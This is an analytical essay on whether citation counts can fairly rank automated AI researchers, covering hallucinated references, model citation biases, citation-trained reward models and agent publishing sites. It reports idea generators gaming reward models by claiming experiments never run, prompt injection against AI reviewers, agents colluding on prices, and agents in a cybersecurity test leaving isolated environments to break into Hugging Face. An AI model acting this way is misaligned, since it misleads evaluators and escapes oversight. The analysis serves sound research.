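Many fabricated references give a real scientist's name with an invented title. An index that counts only links between papers in its own collection can't count such a reference, because the cited paper doesn't exist. Google Scholar, however, also lists works found only in other papers' references, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. If one of these false entries appears on the scientist's profile, her citation total can rise. This happened in the experiment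 by Ibrahim and colleagues, where Google Scholar counted citations to papers that their invented author had never written.

Her h-index would be harder to raise. Fifty references to fifty different invented titles could add 50 citations to her total, but only one to each title. To raise her h-index, many papers would have to repeat the same fabricated references, which can happen when authors copy from earlier reference lists or from Google Scholar.

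An index may also mistake an invented title for a real one. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill, describes how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited his work. He did not recognise the reference, but its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. In such cases, the real paper can gain a citation from someone who has probably never seen it.

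These accidental gains favour people who are already well known. Zhao and colleagues found that real authors named in fabricated references had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in comparable genuine references. The direct effect on scores is still small, because citations on arXiv would rise by only about 0.4% on average even if every fabricated reference there credited a real author.

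The real references in the same papers may matter more. They also cited productive and highly cited authors more often than the references in similar papers did. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and suspect that language models recommended many of these references too.

### Which papers language models choose

Experiments on citation choice support that suspicion. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises work by Algaba and colleagues, who had language models generate reference lists. The models strongly favoured recent, highly cited papers that had short titles and came from prestigious journals or conferences. Human authors also prefer well-known papers, but *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), discussing the same work, describes the models' bias as a stronger version of the human one.

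Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared models with human authors sentence by sentence. They removed citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to write replacements, producing more than 63,000 passages. As in the earlier work, the models cited popular papers too often, but they favoured older papers rather than recent ones. The earlier work asked for a whole list of references, while this study asked for a citation to fit a given passage. The preference for popular work appeared in both tasks, so it looks more dependable than any preference about age.

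The models in that study also criticised cited work less often than people do. A plain citation count doesn't measure this, but an evaluator who reads citing sentences to separate praise from criticism would have less evidence to use. The models may have improved on human habits by citing more distant authors, since people often cite colleagues in their close social network, especially to support a claim.

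AI models also favor some papers for reasons other than fame. In a test reported in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose from random sets of real papers, with signs of prestige hidden and a strict limit on how many they could cite. Models from different companies shared a pattern of preferences that the researchers could predict from the papers' titles and abstracts. The researchers did not detect that pattern in human experts who chose from the same sets. Even the best combination of several models left more than half of the excess concentration. The test covered one topic and did not follow what authors later do with a draft, so the pattern's effect on published citations is unknown.

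One way to reduce fabricated citations is to keep only those on which several models agree. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that requiring agreement among at least three models raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. But if models share the same preferences, this filter will probably also discard real papers that are obscure or don't fit those preferences.

It is less clear whether models favour machine-written research. *RAG Collapse* (2026) tested which retrieved documents models cite when they answer questions, but it used general documents, apparently not research papers. The models cited 9.4% of AI-generated documents and 7.4% of human-written ones, a gap that disappeared after adjustment for quality. But they cited 38.9% of the documents they had written themselves. Even after the adjustment, models were about 26 percentage points more likely to cite a document if they had written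 it.

Part of this may be a preference for documents that give the answer the model would have given anyway, and the researchers suggest testing documents that give a different answer. If the effect carries over to research, an automated researcher built on a popular model could gain citations from every scientist who uses the same model as an assistant. Those citations would look like support from many unconnected people, and discounting self-citations would not remove them.

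### From cited to retrieved to cited again

An AI assistant's preference for highly cited papers can reinforce itself. A highly cited paper appears in more reference lists, so a language model's training data contains its title more often. The paper may also rank higher when an AI assistant searches for sources. When the assistant recommends it and an author cites it, the new citation makes the next recommendation more likely.

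An invented example shows how much the strength of the preference matters. Two papers are equally good, but one has 60 citations and the other 40. If each new author picks between them in proportion to their counts, the leader can expect to keep 60% of the total. Suppose instead that assistants choose in proportion to the square of the counts. The leader then gets 3,600 ÷ (3,600 + 1,600), or 69%, of the next 100 citations. Updating the counts after every 100 gives these results:

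| New citations so far | Leader's share of the latest 100 | Leader's total | Other paper's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 69% | 129 | 71 |
| 200 | 77% | 206 | 94 |
| 300 | 83% | 289 | 111 |

The lead has grown from 20 citations to 178, with no difference in quality. Nobody has measured this whole loop in the published literature, and authors who read widely for themselves will weaken it. The loop puts new papers at a disadvantage, including those by an honest automated researcher, unless their text happens to suit the models.

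### How many judgements are in a hundred citations?

The case for counting citations depends on independent citers, and a simple formula shows how much is lost without them. Suppose that each of n citers judges a paper with some error, and that the errors of any two citers have a correlation of ρ. The average of their judgements is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

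effective judgements = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Citations | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 34 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 48 | 9.9 |

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand citations contain about as much information as ten independent opinions, and adding more citations can't raise the total above ten. Human citers were never fully independent either, because they read the same famous papers and follow the same fashions. Nobody has measured this correlation for human authors or for those who use AI, so these values are only examples. Shared software, reading lists and model preferences raise the correlation, while the models' habit of citing outside an author's social circle may lower it slightly.

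If new citations come from the same few models and templates, an evaluator who distrusts a small count won't learn much more by waiting for it to grow.

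## Does work that attracts citations tend to be correct?

Even citations from a hundred fully independent researchers would mislead an evaluator if the researchers were citing work for reasons other than its correctness. They may cite a finding because it is surprising or widely discussed, and neither makes it true. One way to check whether highly cited work tends to be correct is to look at papers whose experiments other scientists have since repeated.

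### Papers that failed to replicate

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) used public data on replications of studies from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. They found that papers whose results failed to replicate had more citations than papers whose results replicated. Times Higher Education reports a sample of 80 replication studies and an average gap of 16 citations a year. UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* reports a total gap of 153 citations, or about nine and a half years at that rate.

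Among papers from *Nature* and *Science*, the gap was 38 to 44 citations a year, but it is based on only eight papers that failed and 13 that succeeded. Citation counts are so skewed that one paper could produce most of a gap like this. If one of the eight failed papers had 320 more citations a year than the others, it would raise that group's average by 40.

The gap stayed the same after the failed replications were published, and only 12% of later citations to the failed findings mentioned the failure, so criticism did not create the gap. Some of the other 88% may have been for a paper's method or question, which a failed replication doesn't necessarily discredit. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original result wrong, because the second study may have been too small or differed in some important way.

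Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* also mentions a 2020 analysis in which papers that failed to replicate spread through the literature about as quickly as papers that replicated. That result suggests no relationship between citations and replication, while the finding that failed papers are cited more suggests a negative one. Neither suggests the clear positive relationship that a citation score needs, at least among papers from prominent journals in these fields.

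### How journals could produce the gap

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy point out that experts can predict fairly well which papers will replicate, so it is puzzling that journals accept the others. They suggest, according to UC San Diego, that reviewers set a lower standard for reproducibility when a result is more interesting. Interesting results also attract citations.

An invented example shows that this could be enough to explain the finding. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which half are interesting and half are sound, with no connection between the two. Interesting papers get 30 citations a year and dull ones get 10, whether or not they are sound. The journal rejects only the 250 manuscripts that are both dull and unsound, which leaves these:

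| Published papers | Number | Citations a year |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting and sound | 250 | 30 |
| Interesting but unsound | 250 | 30 |
| Dull but sound | 250 | 10 |

The unsound papers average 30 citations a year and the sound ones average 20, although nobody prefers to cite unsound work. An evaluator who picked the 500 most cited papers would get the interesting ones, only half of which are sound, whereas two-thirds would be sound if she picked at random.

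Preprints by automated researchers pass through no such filter, so this mechanism wouldn't make their citations a sign of unsound work. Citations wouldn't be a sign of sound work either, since sound and unsound papers would both average 20 citations a year among all 1,000 manuscripts.

### Where citations and experts agree

There is also evidence that experts tend to rate highly cited work well. For example, in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained AI models to predict which of two papers had more citations, then tested them on 611 pairs of submissions to the ICLR conference. The best model picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5% of pairs, compared with 76.8% before it was trained on citations. So at least some of what predicts citations also predicts good reviews.

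The test was easy, however, because the papers came from the top and bottom tenths of each year's scores. The median gap between the two papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Tong and colleagues had also removed papers whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence. Hoepner and colleagues found a weak link between citations and review scores when they looked only at accepted papers. Both results can be true if citation counts match reviewers' judgments of very good and very bad papers but not of those in between.

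Tong and colleagues ran a similar test with Altmetric scores, which add up a paper's mentions in news, social media, policy documents and other online sources. The same model picked the paper with the higher score in 86.3% of 599 pairs. They acknowledge that this score measures attention, not quality. The model, which learned from citations, therefore predicts publicity about as well as it predicts reviewers' opinions.

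Citations are probably a better guide to correctness when the people citing a paper have to use it. Tong and colleagues' examples include two highly cited papers, one on a technique for identifying particles at the Large Hadron Collider and one on a software library for three-dimensional data. A physicist who applies a faulty technique or a programmer who installs a broken library is likely to notice, but a psychologist can cite a surprising finding in an introduction without testing it. The replication studies may therefore understate how well citations indicate correctness for tools and methods, though probably only a minority of citations come from people who use the work they cite.

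### Training a judge on citations

Tong and colleagues wanted to teach AI systems what they call scientific taste, the ability to recognise and propose research that will have lasting impact. They define a paper's impact as the number of citations it can expect over all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations paper p receives in year t, and E is the expected value. A model has good judgement if it can tell which of two papers has higher impact, and good ideas if its own proposals have high impact. The definition of impact does not include correctness, so a false result with 500 expected citations has more impact than a true one with 400.

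They took 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv up to the end of 2024 and paired those from the same subcategory and a similar date. They kept a pair if the citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the larger count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but one with 40 and 32 does not, because eight is only 20% of 40. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

The judge reads the title, abstract and date of each paper, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which one has more citations. During training it receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Tong and colleagues trained judges of several sizes, and the best had 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

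That judge was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. The test pairs were easier than the training data because the papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and at least 50%. But the scoring was stricter, since the judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and had to be right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Hoepner and colleagues' 60.8% came from a different test, in which guessing would score 50%.

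The judge did just as well on newer papers. It scored 83.1% on 904 pairs from 2025 and 81.4% on the pairs from the last four months of that year, which it can't have memorised because they appeared after the release of the model it was built on. Training also helped when both papers in a pair were linked to the same computer scientist, so the judge had learned more than which people are famous. It did worse on biology, which was not in its training data. Training raised its score on 160 pairs of biology preprints from 65.0% to 70.6%.

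OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no training on these pairs, scored 81.6% on the main test. Large language models can evidently already predict fairly well what gets cited, so an automated researcher built on one could optimize for citations without a specially trained judge.

The judge's written reasoning suggests what it bases its choices on, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. It preferred Google's report on Gemini 2.5 to a paper on extracting information from text, partly because of Google's "brand power". In another pair, it chose a report on the language model Kimi k1.5 over a temporal logic paper with computer-checked proofs. Both choices correctly predicted which paper was cited more, and Tong and colleagues praise the second for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". That is sensible advice for predicting citations, but someone looking for the paper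 more likely to be correct would have good reason to choose the one with checked proofs.

### Rewarding ideas that win

Tong and colleagues next used a judge to train a generator of research ideas:

1. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes eight follow-up ideas, each with its own title and abstract.
2. The judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons, and says which would have more citations if both appeared at the same time.
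3. Each idea's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. An idea that beats five of them gets 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71.
4. Training makes the generator more likely to write ideas like those that did better than the rest of their group.

The judge for this stage had 4 billion parameters and scored 77.3% on the main test, below the best judge. That figure may not apply here, because the test used published papers with very different citation counts, and eight ideas that one model derives from one paper probably differ much less.

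A panel of three AI models compared ideas from the larger of two generators with ideas from the same model before training. By majority vote, the panel chose the trained generator's idea for 81.5% of 200 papers from the months covered by the training data, and for 83.0% of 200 later papers. The panel answered the same question as the judge, which was which idea would have the higher citation count. The result therefore shows that other AI models also predicted more citations for the trained generator's ideas. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by pointing out that it picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time.

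The researchers also trained a generator with a judge that was not trained on the citation data. This generator's ideas beat those of the untrained model 73.0% of the time on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the second. These rates are 23 and 20.5 points above an even 50%, compared with gains of 31.5 and 33 points when the judge was trained on citation data. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the generator to score well with a language model, and training the judge on the 720,341 citation pairs added the rest.

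The larger generator's ideas also beat those of GPT-5.2 in 61.0% of comparisons and GLM-5 in 58.5%, but they won only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. The same three models made up the judging panel. Tong and colleagues conclude that their system's ideas have higher potential impact than those of strong existing models, but their figures support this for only two of the three.

They acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas and that the evaluation relies mainly on language models. They also warn that such systems could be used to produce poor ideas in bulk.

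### Separating the idea from its topic

Kale and colleagues object that a judge trained this way compares papers with different aims, so it can succeed by noticing which topic is popular or how boldly an abstract states its results. They tried to avoid this with about 100,000 computer-science papers. A language model divided each paper into a research goal and an idea for reaching it, and had instructions to leave out the results. Kale and colleagues then divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted the papers into five bins:

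| Bin | Citations per year |
|---|---|
| Very low | up to 0.32 |
| Low | above 0.32 and below 5 |
| Medium | 5 to below 15 |
| High | 15 to below 40 |
| Very high | 40 or more |

The reward model takes a goal and an idea and predicts the bin. It predicted the correct bin 48.0% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing, and was within one bin 90.6% of the time. GPT-5, without this training, predicted the correct bin 27.7% of the time.

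Much of this may still come from the topic. When Kale and colleagues gave a simple statistical model only the words of the research goal, it was right 34.46% of the time. Adding the words of the idea raised this to 36.15%. The reward model is much more capable and may get more from the idea, but Kale and colleagues do not report its accuracy with the goal alone.

During training, the generator writes four ideas for the same goal, and the reward model has to identify the best one. Each real paper supplied only one idea for its goal, so the 48.0% doesn't show whether the reward model can rank several ideas for the same goal.

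Kale and colleagues trained their generator in two stages. It first learned to imitate the ideas in real papers, and then practised writing ideas that the reward model scored highly. For 7,472 goals, they asked three OpenAI models whether the generated idea promised a contribution at least comparable to the real paper's idea. These are the percentages that each evaluator accepted:

| Evaluator | Before training | After imitation | After citation reward |
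|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

All three evaluators preferred the generator trained on predicted citations. They disagreed widely about how good its ideas were, and GPT-5.1, the newest of the three, rejected four out of five of them. The 51.66% figure is therefore useful for comparing the generators but is weak evidence of how often the ideas match real research.

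Kale and colleagues also report an average score of 0.763 when each success is weighted from 1 to 5 according to the real paper's bin. That figure can't be right under their definition. There were 3,860 successes and about 1,550 papers in each of the lower bins, so the average would be at least 0.93 even if the successes filled the lowest bins first. The percentages in the table don't depend on this calculation.

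The study has better safeguards than Tong and colleagues' in some ways. The reward model and the generator were trained on separate sets of papers, so the generator could not benefit from the reward model having memorized particular papers. The evaluators took no part in the training, answered a broader question than which idea would get more citations, and had the real idea for comparison. They were instructed to reject borderline cases and not to reward ambition alone. Kale and colleagues also warn that people could use such a system to produce ideas aimed at citations instead of knowledge.

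### Impressive ideas that nobody has tried

Neither reward model could check whether an idea works, because each received only a description. A generator can therefore easily earn a high reward by describing success. For example, Tong and colleagues' trained generator proposed a way for language models to explore unlikely solutions during training. It wrote in the abstract that the method found more correct answers in mathematics and programming, although nobody had run the experiment.

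The untrained model made similar claims, probably because the prompt asked for something like the abstract of an ordinary paper. Citation training did not create this problem, but the reward didn't discourage it. Gemini 3 Pro, a panel member, preferred the trained generator's idea partly because it was "better-branded".

Kale and colleagues instructed their generators not to claim results, but one sample from the generator trained on predicted citations included a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks for a method of detecting fake faces. The untrained generator's output for the same goal contained no such claim. One sample can't show a trend, but it shows that the reward model and a written prohibition did not reliably prevent invented results.

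Kale and colleagues describe the later ideas as more concrete, with named components and clearer steps. That could be an improvement, because vague ideas are hard to test. But a language model can easily add a named component to a description, whether or not the component would help. The evaluators' instructions also listed specificity among the things to look for. Somebody would have to build the systems to find out whether the extra detail made them better.

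Agreement among AI evaluators is weak evidence that people would agree with them. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 2,000 research ideas from three AI models and two PhD researchers, and trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's scores agreed with Gemini 3.7 Flash on 91.3% of pairs, but with the two researchers on 54.4% and 45.8%, about what guessing would achieve. The one trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's scores agreed with the researchers on 67.1% and 62.0% of pairs. Reward models trained on the two researchers' ratings each predicted the other researcher's preferences about 75% of the time.

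Two researchers are too few to represent scientists in general, and scientists don't all want the same thing. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, found that quantum researchers sometimes disagreed about which of two proposals was preferable. They also cite evidence that AI judgements of a proposal don't always predict the quality of the finished research. But the ratings that Gu and colleagues collected show that even a nearly unanimous vote among AI models can be a poor predictor of a particular expert's opinion.

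### When optimisation goes too far

A reward model's errors matter more as a generator trains against it. At first, the generator can often raise its score most easily by writing better ideas, but later the easiest way may be to find descriptions that the reward model overrates. The predicted score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

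Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with a substitute for human judgement. They treated one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised against the smaller ones while watching the large one's score. When they wrote n answers and kept the one with the highest predicted score, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

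Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary output, α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the errors catch up. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve gives the following results:

| Ideas written for each one kept | True score of the one kept |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.38 |

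In this example, a laboratory that kept the best of 150 ideas would end up with a better idea than one that kept the best of a million, although the second laboratory's winner would have the higher predicted score. Gao and colleagues found that the decline begins later with larger reward models. When the errors are heavy-tailed, as in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, enough optimisation can eliminate the benefit.

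The same thing could happen with predicted citations. Gu and colleagues cite this research and a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that optimising an imperfect reward model can raise its scores without improving the results. They warn that a generator of research ideas could earn high rewards for polished wording, repackaged literature and claims about experiments that never took place. To prevent this, they had another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before scoring it, and deducted points for faults such as unsupported claims. The two PhD researchers preferred their own generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 comparisons. Chance alone would produce 36 or more about one time in 13.

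Neither Tong and colleagues nor Kale and colleagues report a test for overoptimisation; both give results only for the finished generators. Such a test would involve saving the generator at several points during training and scoring its ideas at each point with something more reliable than the reward model, such as human experts or actual experiments. Kale and colleagues give reward hacking, meaning high scores earned by exploiting a reward model's flaws, as a reason for separating their two sets of papers. The separation guards against memorised papers, but not against a reward model that generally scores impressive descriptions too highly.

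Both teams trained their generators for only one pass through the data, so they may have stopped before any decline in quality began. Outside AI evaluators also preferred the results, which suggests that training had not made the ideas worse by their standards. But if those evaluators overrate the same things as the reward model, their ratings could keep rising after the ideas had stopped improving.

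Neither system has shown that it can win citations, either. To test this, someone would have to carry out its ideas, publish the results and wait several years. The citation counts would then show whether the predictions were right, but the replication studies suggest that citations are not a reliable guide to whether the research itself is correct.

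## What breaks when automated researchers are ranked by uptake?

AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through a task without step-by-step instructions, have begun to read and rate research. They can respond to a paper within hours, while human readers take years to cite one. Several websites now let agents post papers, review one another's work and vote on it. No laboratory or funder appears to have used these scores to rank automated researchers yet, so the argument that such rankings would fail rests partly on how agents behave on these sites and partly on arithmetic.

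### Where AI agents publish

The sites differ in what they count. *AgentRxiv*, by researchers at Johns Hopkins and ETH Zurich, describes a preprint server where groups of agents upload papers and search earlier ones for ideas to improve. The researchers judge progress by test results, so a method can do well even if nobody cites it. One group raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 70.2% to 78.2% by finding better ways to prompt it.

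Other sites rely on the opinions of agents. *aiXiv* (2025) presents a platform where agents write papers, review them and revise them in response. The platform has defences against prompt injection (for example, hidden text that tells an AI reviewer to give a high score), so its designers evidently expected some authors to try to game the reviews. *AI-Archive*, a page by its platform's developer, describes a system that tracks each agent's reputation, runs a marketplace for reviews and rewards good contributions with credits. The page does not give the number of papers. The planned platform Traxia would rank agents by a version of the h-index.

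clawXiv, another preprint server for agents, treats an agent's API key as its identity, according to martinreviewer3's *clawxiv-api*, a set of instructions for agents. An API key is the string of characters that a program sends with each request. Unless the server has other checks, an operator with 50 keys could pass for 50 researchers. A different server with a similar name, clawRxiv, lets agents vote papers up or down, according to the instructions on ClaudSkills. Each agent gets one vote per paper, but someone who controls many accounts can still vote many times on the same paper.

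Agent4Science, at the University of Chicago, works more like a forum. The UChicago Data Science Institute says that people configure the agents, then watch them share, review and argue about papers. Claw Times, citing *Nature*, reports roughly 40,000 comments from more than 150 agents, and lists AI safety among the subjects with their own subgroup. A similar forum from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory recorded over 290,000 interactions among 467 agents between March and July 2026, or about 620 per agent, according to *AgentPanel* (2026). *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate* (John, 2026) describes ClawInstitute, a network at Harvard that links agents' posts by topic or citation.

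None of these sources reports anyone gaming the votes or citations. This is only slightly reassuring, because hardly anyone seems to have studied them, and an agent currently has little to gain from a high score.

In one reported case, AI agents favoured work from their own laboratory. Between 19 August and 12 November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories published 936 studies on alphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). People chose the broad themes and the agents chose the hypotheses and methods. The Vietnamese report *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ*, from Kiến Thức, adds that the agents tended to cite work from their own laboratory, but doesn't say how often. This may not be gaming, since agents in one laboratory probably worked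 on related problems and knew about one another's results. But ranking the 35 laboratories by citations would have favoured whichever ran the most agents.

### Attention on Moltbook

The best data on how agents distribute attention come from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from its first twelve days. The Gini index of inequality, where 0 means perfect equality, was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. The top 1% of accounts received 97.0% of all upvotes.

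The 16 most upvoted accounts caused much of this. Without them, the index for upvotes fell to 0.837, still far above the figure for posts. Early arrival also seems to have helped. The first quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the last quarter averaged 1.9. This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because the earliest accounts had up to twelve days to collect votes and the latest had hardly any. The gap between the medians (21 and 1) was much smaller.

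The vote counts look odd. One post had 886,840 upvotes, but Price and colleagues found only 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented. Either hundreds of thousands of silent accounts voted for it or some accounts voted many times. The researchers could see vote totals but not who voted, and the site checked identities so poorly that people may have operated some of the accounts directly.

Later measurements differ somewhat. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports an index of 0.935 for karma, the site's reputation score, and 0.779 for posts, while *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports 0.746 for posts. Attention was more concentrated than output in both studies that measured the two.

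Moltbook also provides some evidence of coordination. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, searched 30 days of activity for posts on which several agents had acted almost simultaneously soon after publication. These posts had about six times as much early interaction as similar posts without a burst, and appeared about 3.4 times as often in samples of the site's feeds. The first figure is partly circular, because a post counts as coordinated only if it has a burst of early interaction. The second is more informative, although an interesting post would attract both quick reactions and a better place in the feed without any coordination. Mukherjee and colleagues caution that nobody has confirmed which bursts were deliberate.

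Much of what agents voted on was parody religion or advertising for crypto tokens, so the Moltbook figures measure attention and provide almost no evidence about scientific judgement. The nearest to an exception is Wieczorek's (2026) study of 357 posts about science and research, *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* It found that agents responded well to posts about their own consciousness, existence and ethics, which formed a separate group from purely scientific discussion. If agents that do research have the same tastes, papers about AI agents would gain votes because the voters are AI agents themselves.

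### A simulated research field

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates science more closely. Its researchers are agents that all run on one language model, Qwen3-32B. Each year an agent chooses a research direction, picks a real computer-science paper to submit as its own, and cites earlier papers. Other agents review the submissions and decide who gets funding, and an agent that runs out of money drops out.

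In three simulated worlds of 5,000 researchers, the Gini index for citations stayed near 0.55 for ten years. Self-citations made up only 308 of 75,661 citations (0.41%), and removing them changed the index by at most 0.0005. Citations can therefore become very unequal without anyone trying to inflate them, so a skewed ranking is not a sign of cheating.

The 0.41% is a poor forecast for real automated researchers, though. The figure was 11% among Norwegian scientists. The simulated agents submitted papers that other people had written, so an agent's papers might be barely related to each other, and it had less reason to cite its earlier ones.

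None of the main experiments rewarded agents for being cited. Reviewers of funding applications considered an agent's record of accepted and rejected papers, its potential and its fit with the programme. The simulation therefore can't show whether agents would form citation rings if their funding depended on citations. It does suggest that agents might respond honestly by exploring new topics close to their existing expertise. Agents that did this had more citation success than those that kept to their existing topics or moved to distant ones, and worlds where this strategy was common kept a wider range of topics. If a citation reward merely taught agents to copy that strategy, the simulated field would benefit. However, the simulated agents couldn't write 50 empty papers to cite themselves, as real agents could.

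### Citers that think alike

A large citation count is good evidence only if the citers judge independently, and agents that run on the same model may not. *RAG Collapse* found that models cite documents they wrote more often than others of similar quality, and *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* found that even models from different companies share preferences among papers.

The ideas that agents produce are alike too. In *A Society of Researchers* (2026), Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, who run about ten thousand research agents, cite a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 machine-generated research ideas were not duplicates. They also cite evidence that agents start out similar even when they run on different families of models. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that agents without human direction in the alphaXiv experiment clustered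 around small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. About 20% of their studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of human papers. Agents that keep producing the same idea will presumably also find the same earlier papers relevant.

Shared blind spots are more worrying than shared tastes. Two AI judges gave a sample of the alphaXiv papers an average of 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, and gave comparable human preprints 7.00. Yet when important review comments were checked by running the code and comparing it with the data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases, Kiến Thức reports. Times Higher Education quotes the experiment's organisers as saying that agents overlooked errors in experimental code when they judged the text alone. An agent deciding what to cite will often have read only the text. If a hundred copies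 of it miss the same error and cite the flawed paper, the paper gains a hundred citations from one mistake.

Agents do sometimes disagree. Several of Asaria and colleagues' laboratories, which had never communicated, tested the same claim about training language models and reached different conclusions. These agents had run experiments, and their designers had given them different roles and risk tolerances. Citations from such agents would be worth more than citations from identical assistants that had skimmed the same abstract.

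Agents might also coordinate on purpose. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test built a message board, which they used to divide up the work and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Asaria and colleagues, the agents invented recruiting roles and procedures for vetoing one another's plans, and were pursuing the goals of the evaluation when they left their isolated environments. Agents may be able to coordinate without messaging one another. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents kept prices above the competitive level even though they could see only one another's prices. They also describe simulated markets where enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while written instructions not to collude made no reliable difference.

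A citation ring would be much easier to organise than an intrusion. Researchers have observed that agents share preferences and can collude. It is still an inference that they would do so to raise a citation ranking, because nobody has run an experiment in which a population of research agents competes for citations.

### The score arrives too late

A ranking is useful to a laboratory while the laboratory can still choose between the systems on it. If a developer replaces its automated researcher every three months and counts citations after two years, the score will be for a system eight versions old. Working at the speed of FARS, that system could have written about 7,700 papers before its first score was available.

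Models already change at roughly this pace. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of agents to work on six areas of theory and applied science and got more material within weeks than they could review in months. They argued that their case did not depend on the newest models, because some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been public for almost two months. They also observe that models improve over months while institutions change over years.

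Waiting may not even produce a clear answer. In Jin and colleagues' simulation, accepted papers averaged only one or two citations three years after publication. With counts that low, one extra citation can move a paper ahead of a large share of the others.

An evaluator who can't wait for citations to accumulate has three obvious substitutes, but each brings back an earlier problem. She could use counts from the first few weeks, but these depend heavily on who noticed the paper first. *Form Without Function* cites an experiment on human platforms in which giving a post one upvote made later upvotes 32% more likely. She could use votes from agents, which arrive quickly but may all come from one model. Or she could use a reward model that predicts citations, as Tong et al. and Kale et al. did, but its only input is the description of the work.

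The delay before citations arrive has been observed. Its effect on evaluators is an inference, but it is fairly safe to infer that they would turn to predicted citations, because researchers who wanted to train models on citations have already built such predictors. A laboratory that ranks its systems by predicted citations may never check the real ones, since nobody will still be using those systems when the citations arrive.

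### The volume of papers decides who votes

A system that writes more papers has more influence over which research looks important, because each paper adds a citation to every work it references. This matters most in a small field such as AI safety, where a modest number of machine-written papers could outnumber the human ones.

Take some invented figures. Human authors publish 1,000 safety papers a year, each with 12 references to other work in the field, and automated researchers publish another 3,000 with the same number. The human papers make 12,000 citations and the AI-written papers make 36,000, so

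AI-written share of votes = 36,000 ÷ (12,000 + 36,000) = 75%

If the AI-written papers had 24 such references each, their share would be 86%. Nobody would need to break a rule or spend much. At The AI Scientist's $15 per paper, 3,000 papers would cost $45,000, and one system working at the speed of FARS would finish them in about nine and a half months.

A majority like this can overturn the judgement of the human authors. Suppose two papers appeal to different readers:

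| | Cited by human papers | Cited by AI-written papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 80 |
| Paper B | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 100 |

Human authors cited paper A five times as often as paper B, but paper B ranks higher when agents' citations are added. Paper B might deserve its rank, but the total doesn't show whether the agents noticed something that people missed or preferred its title.

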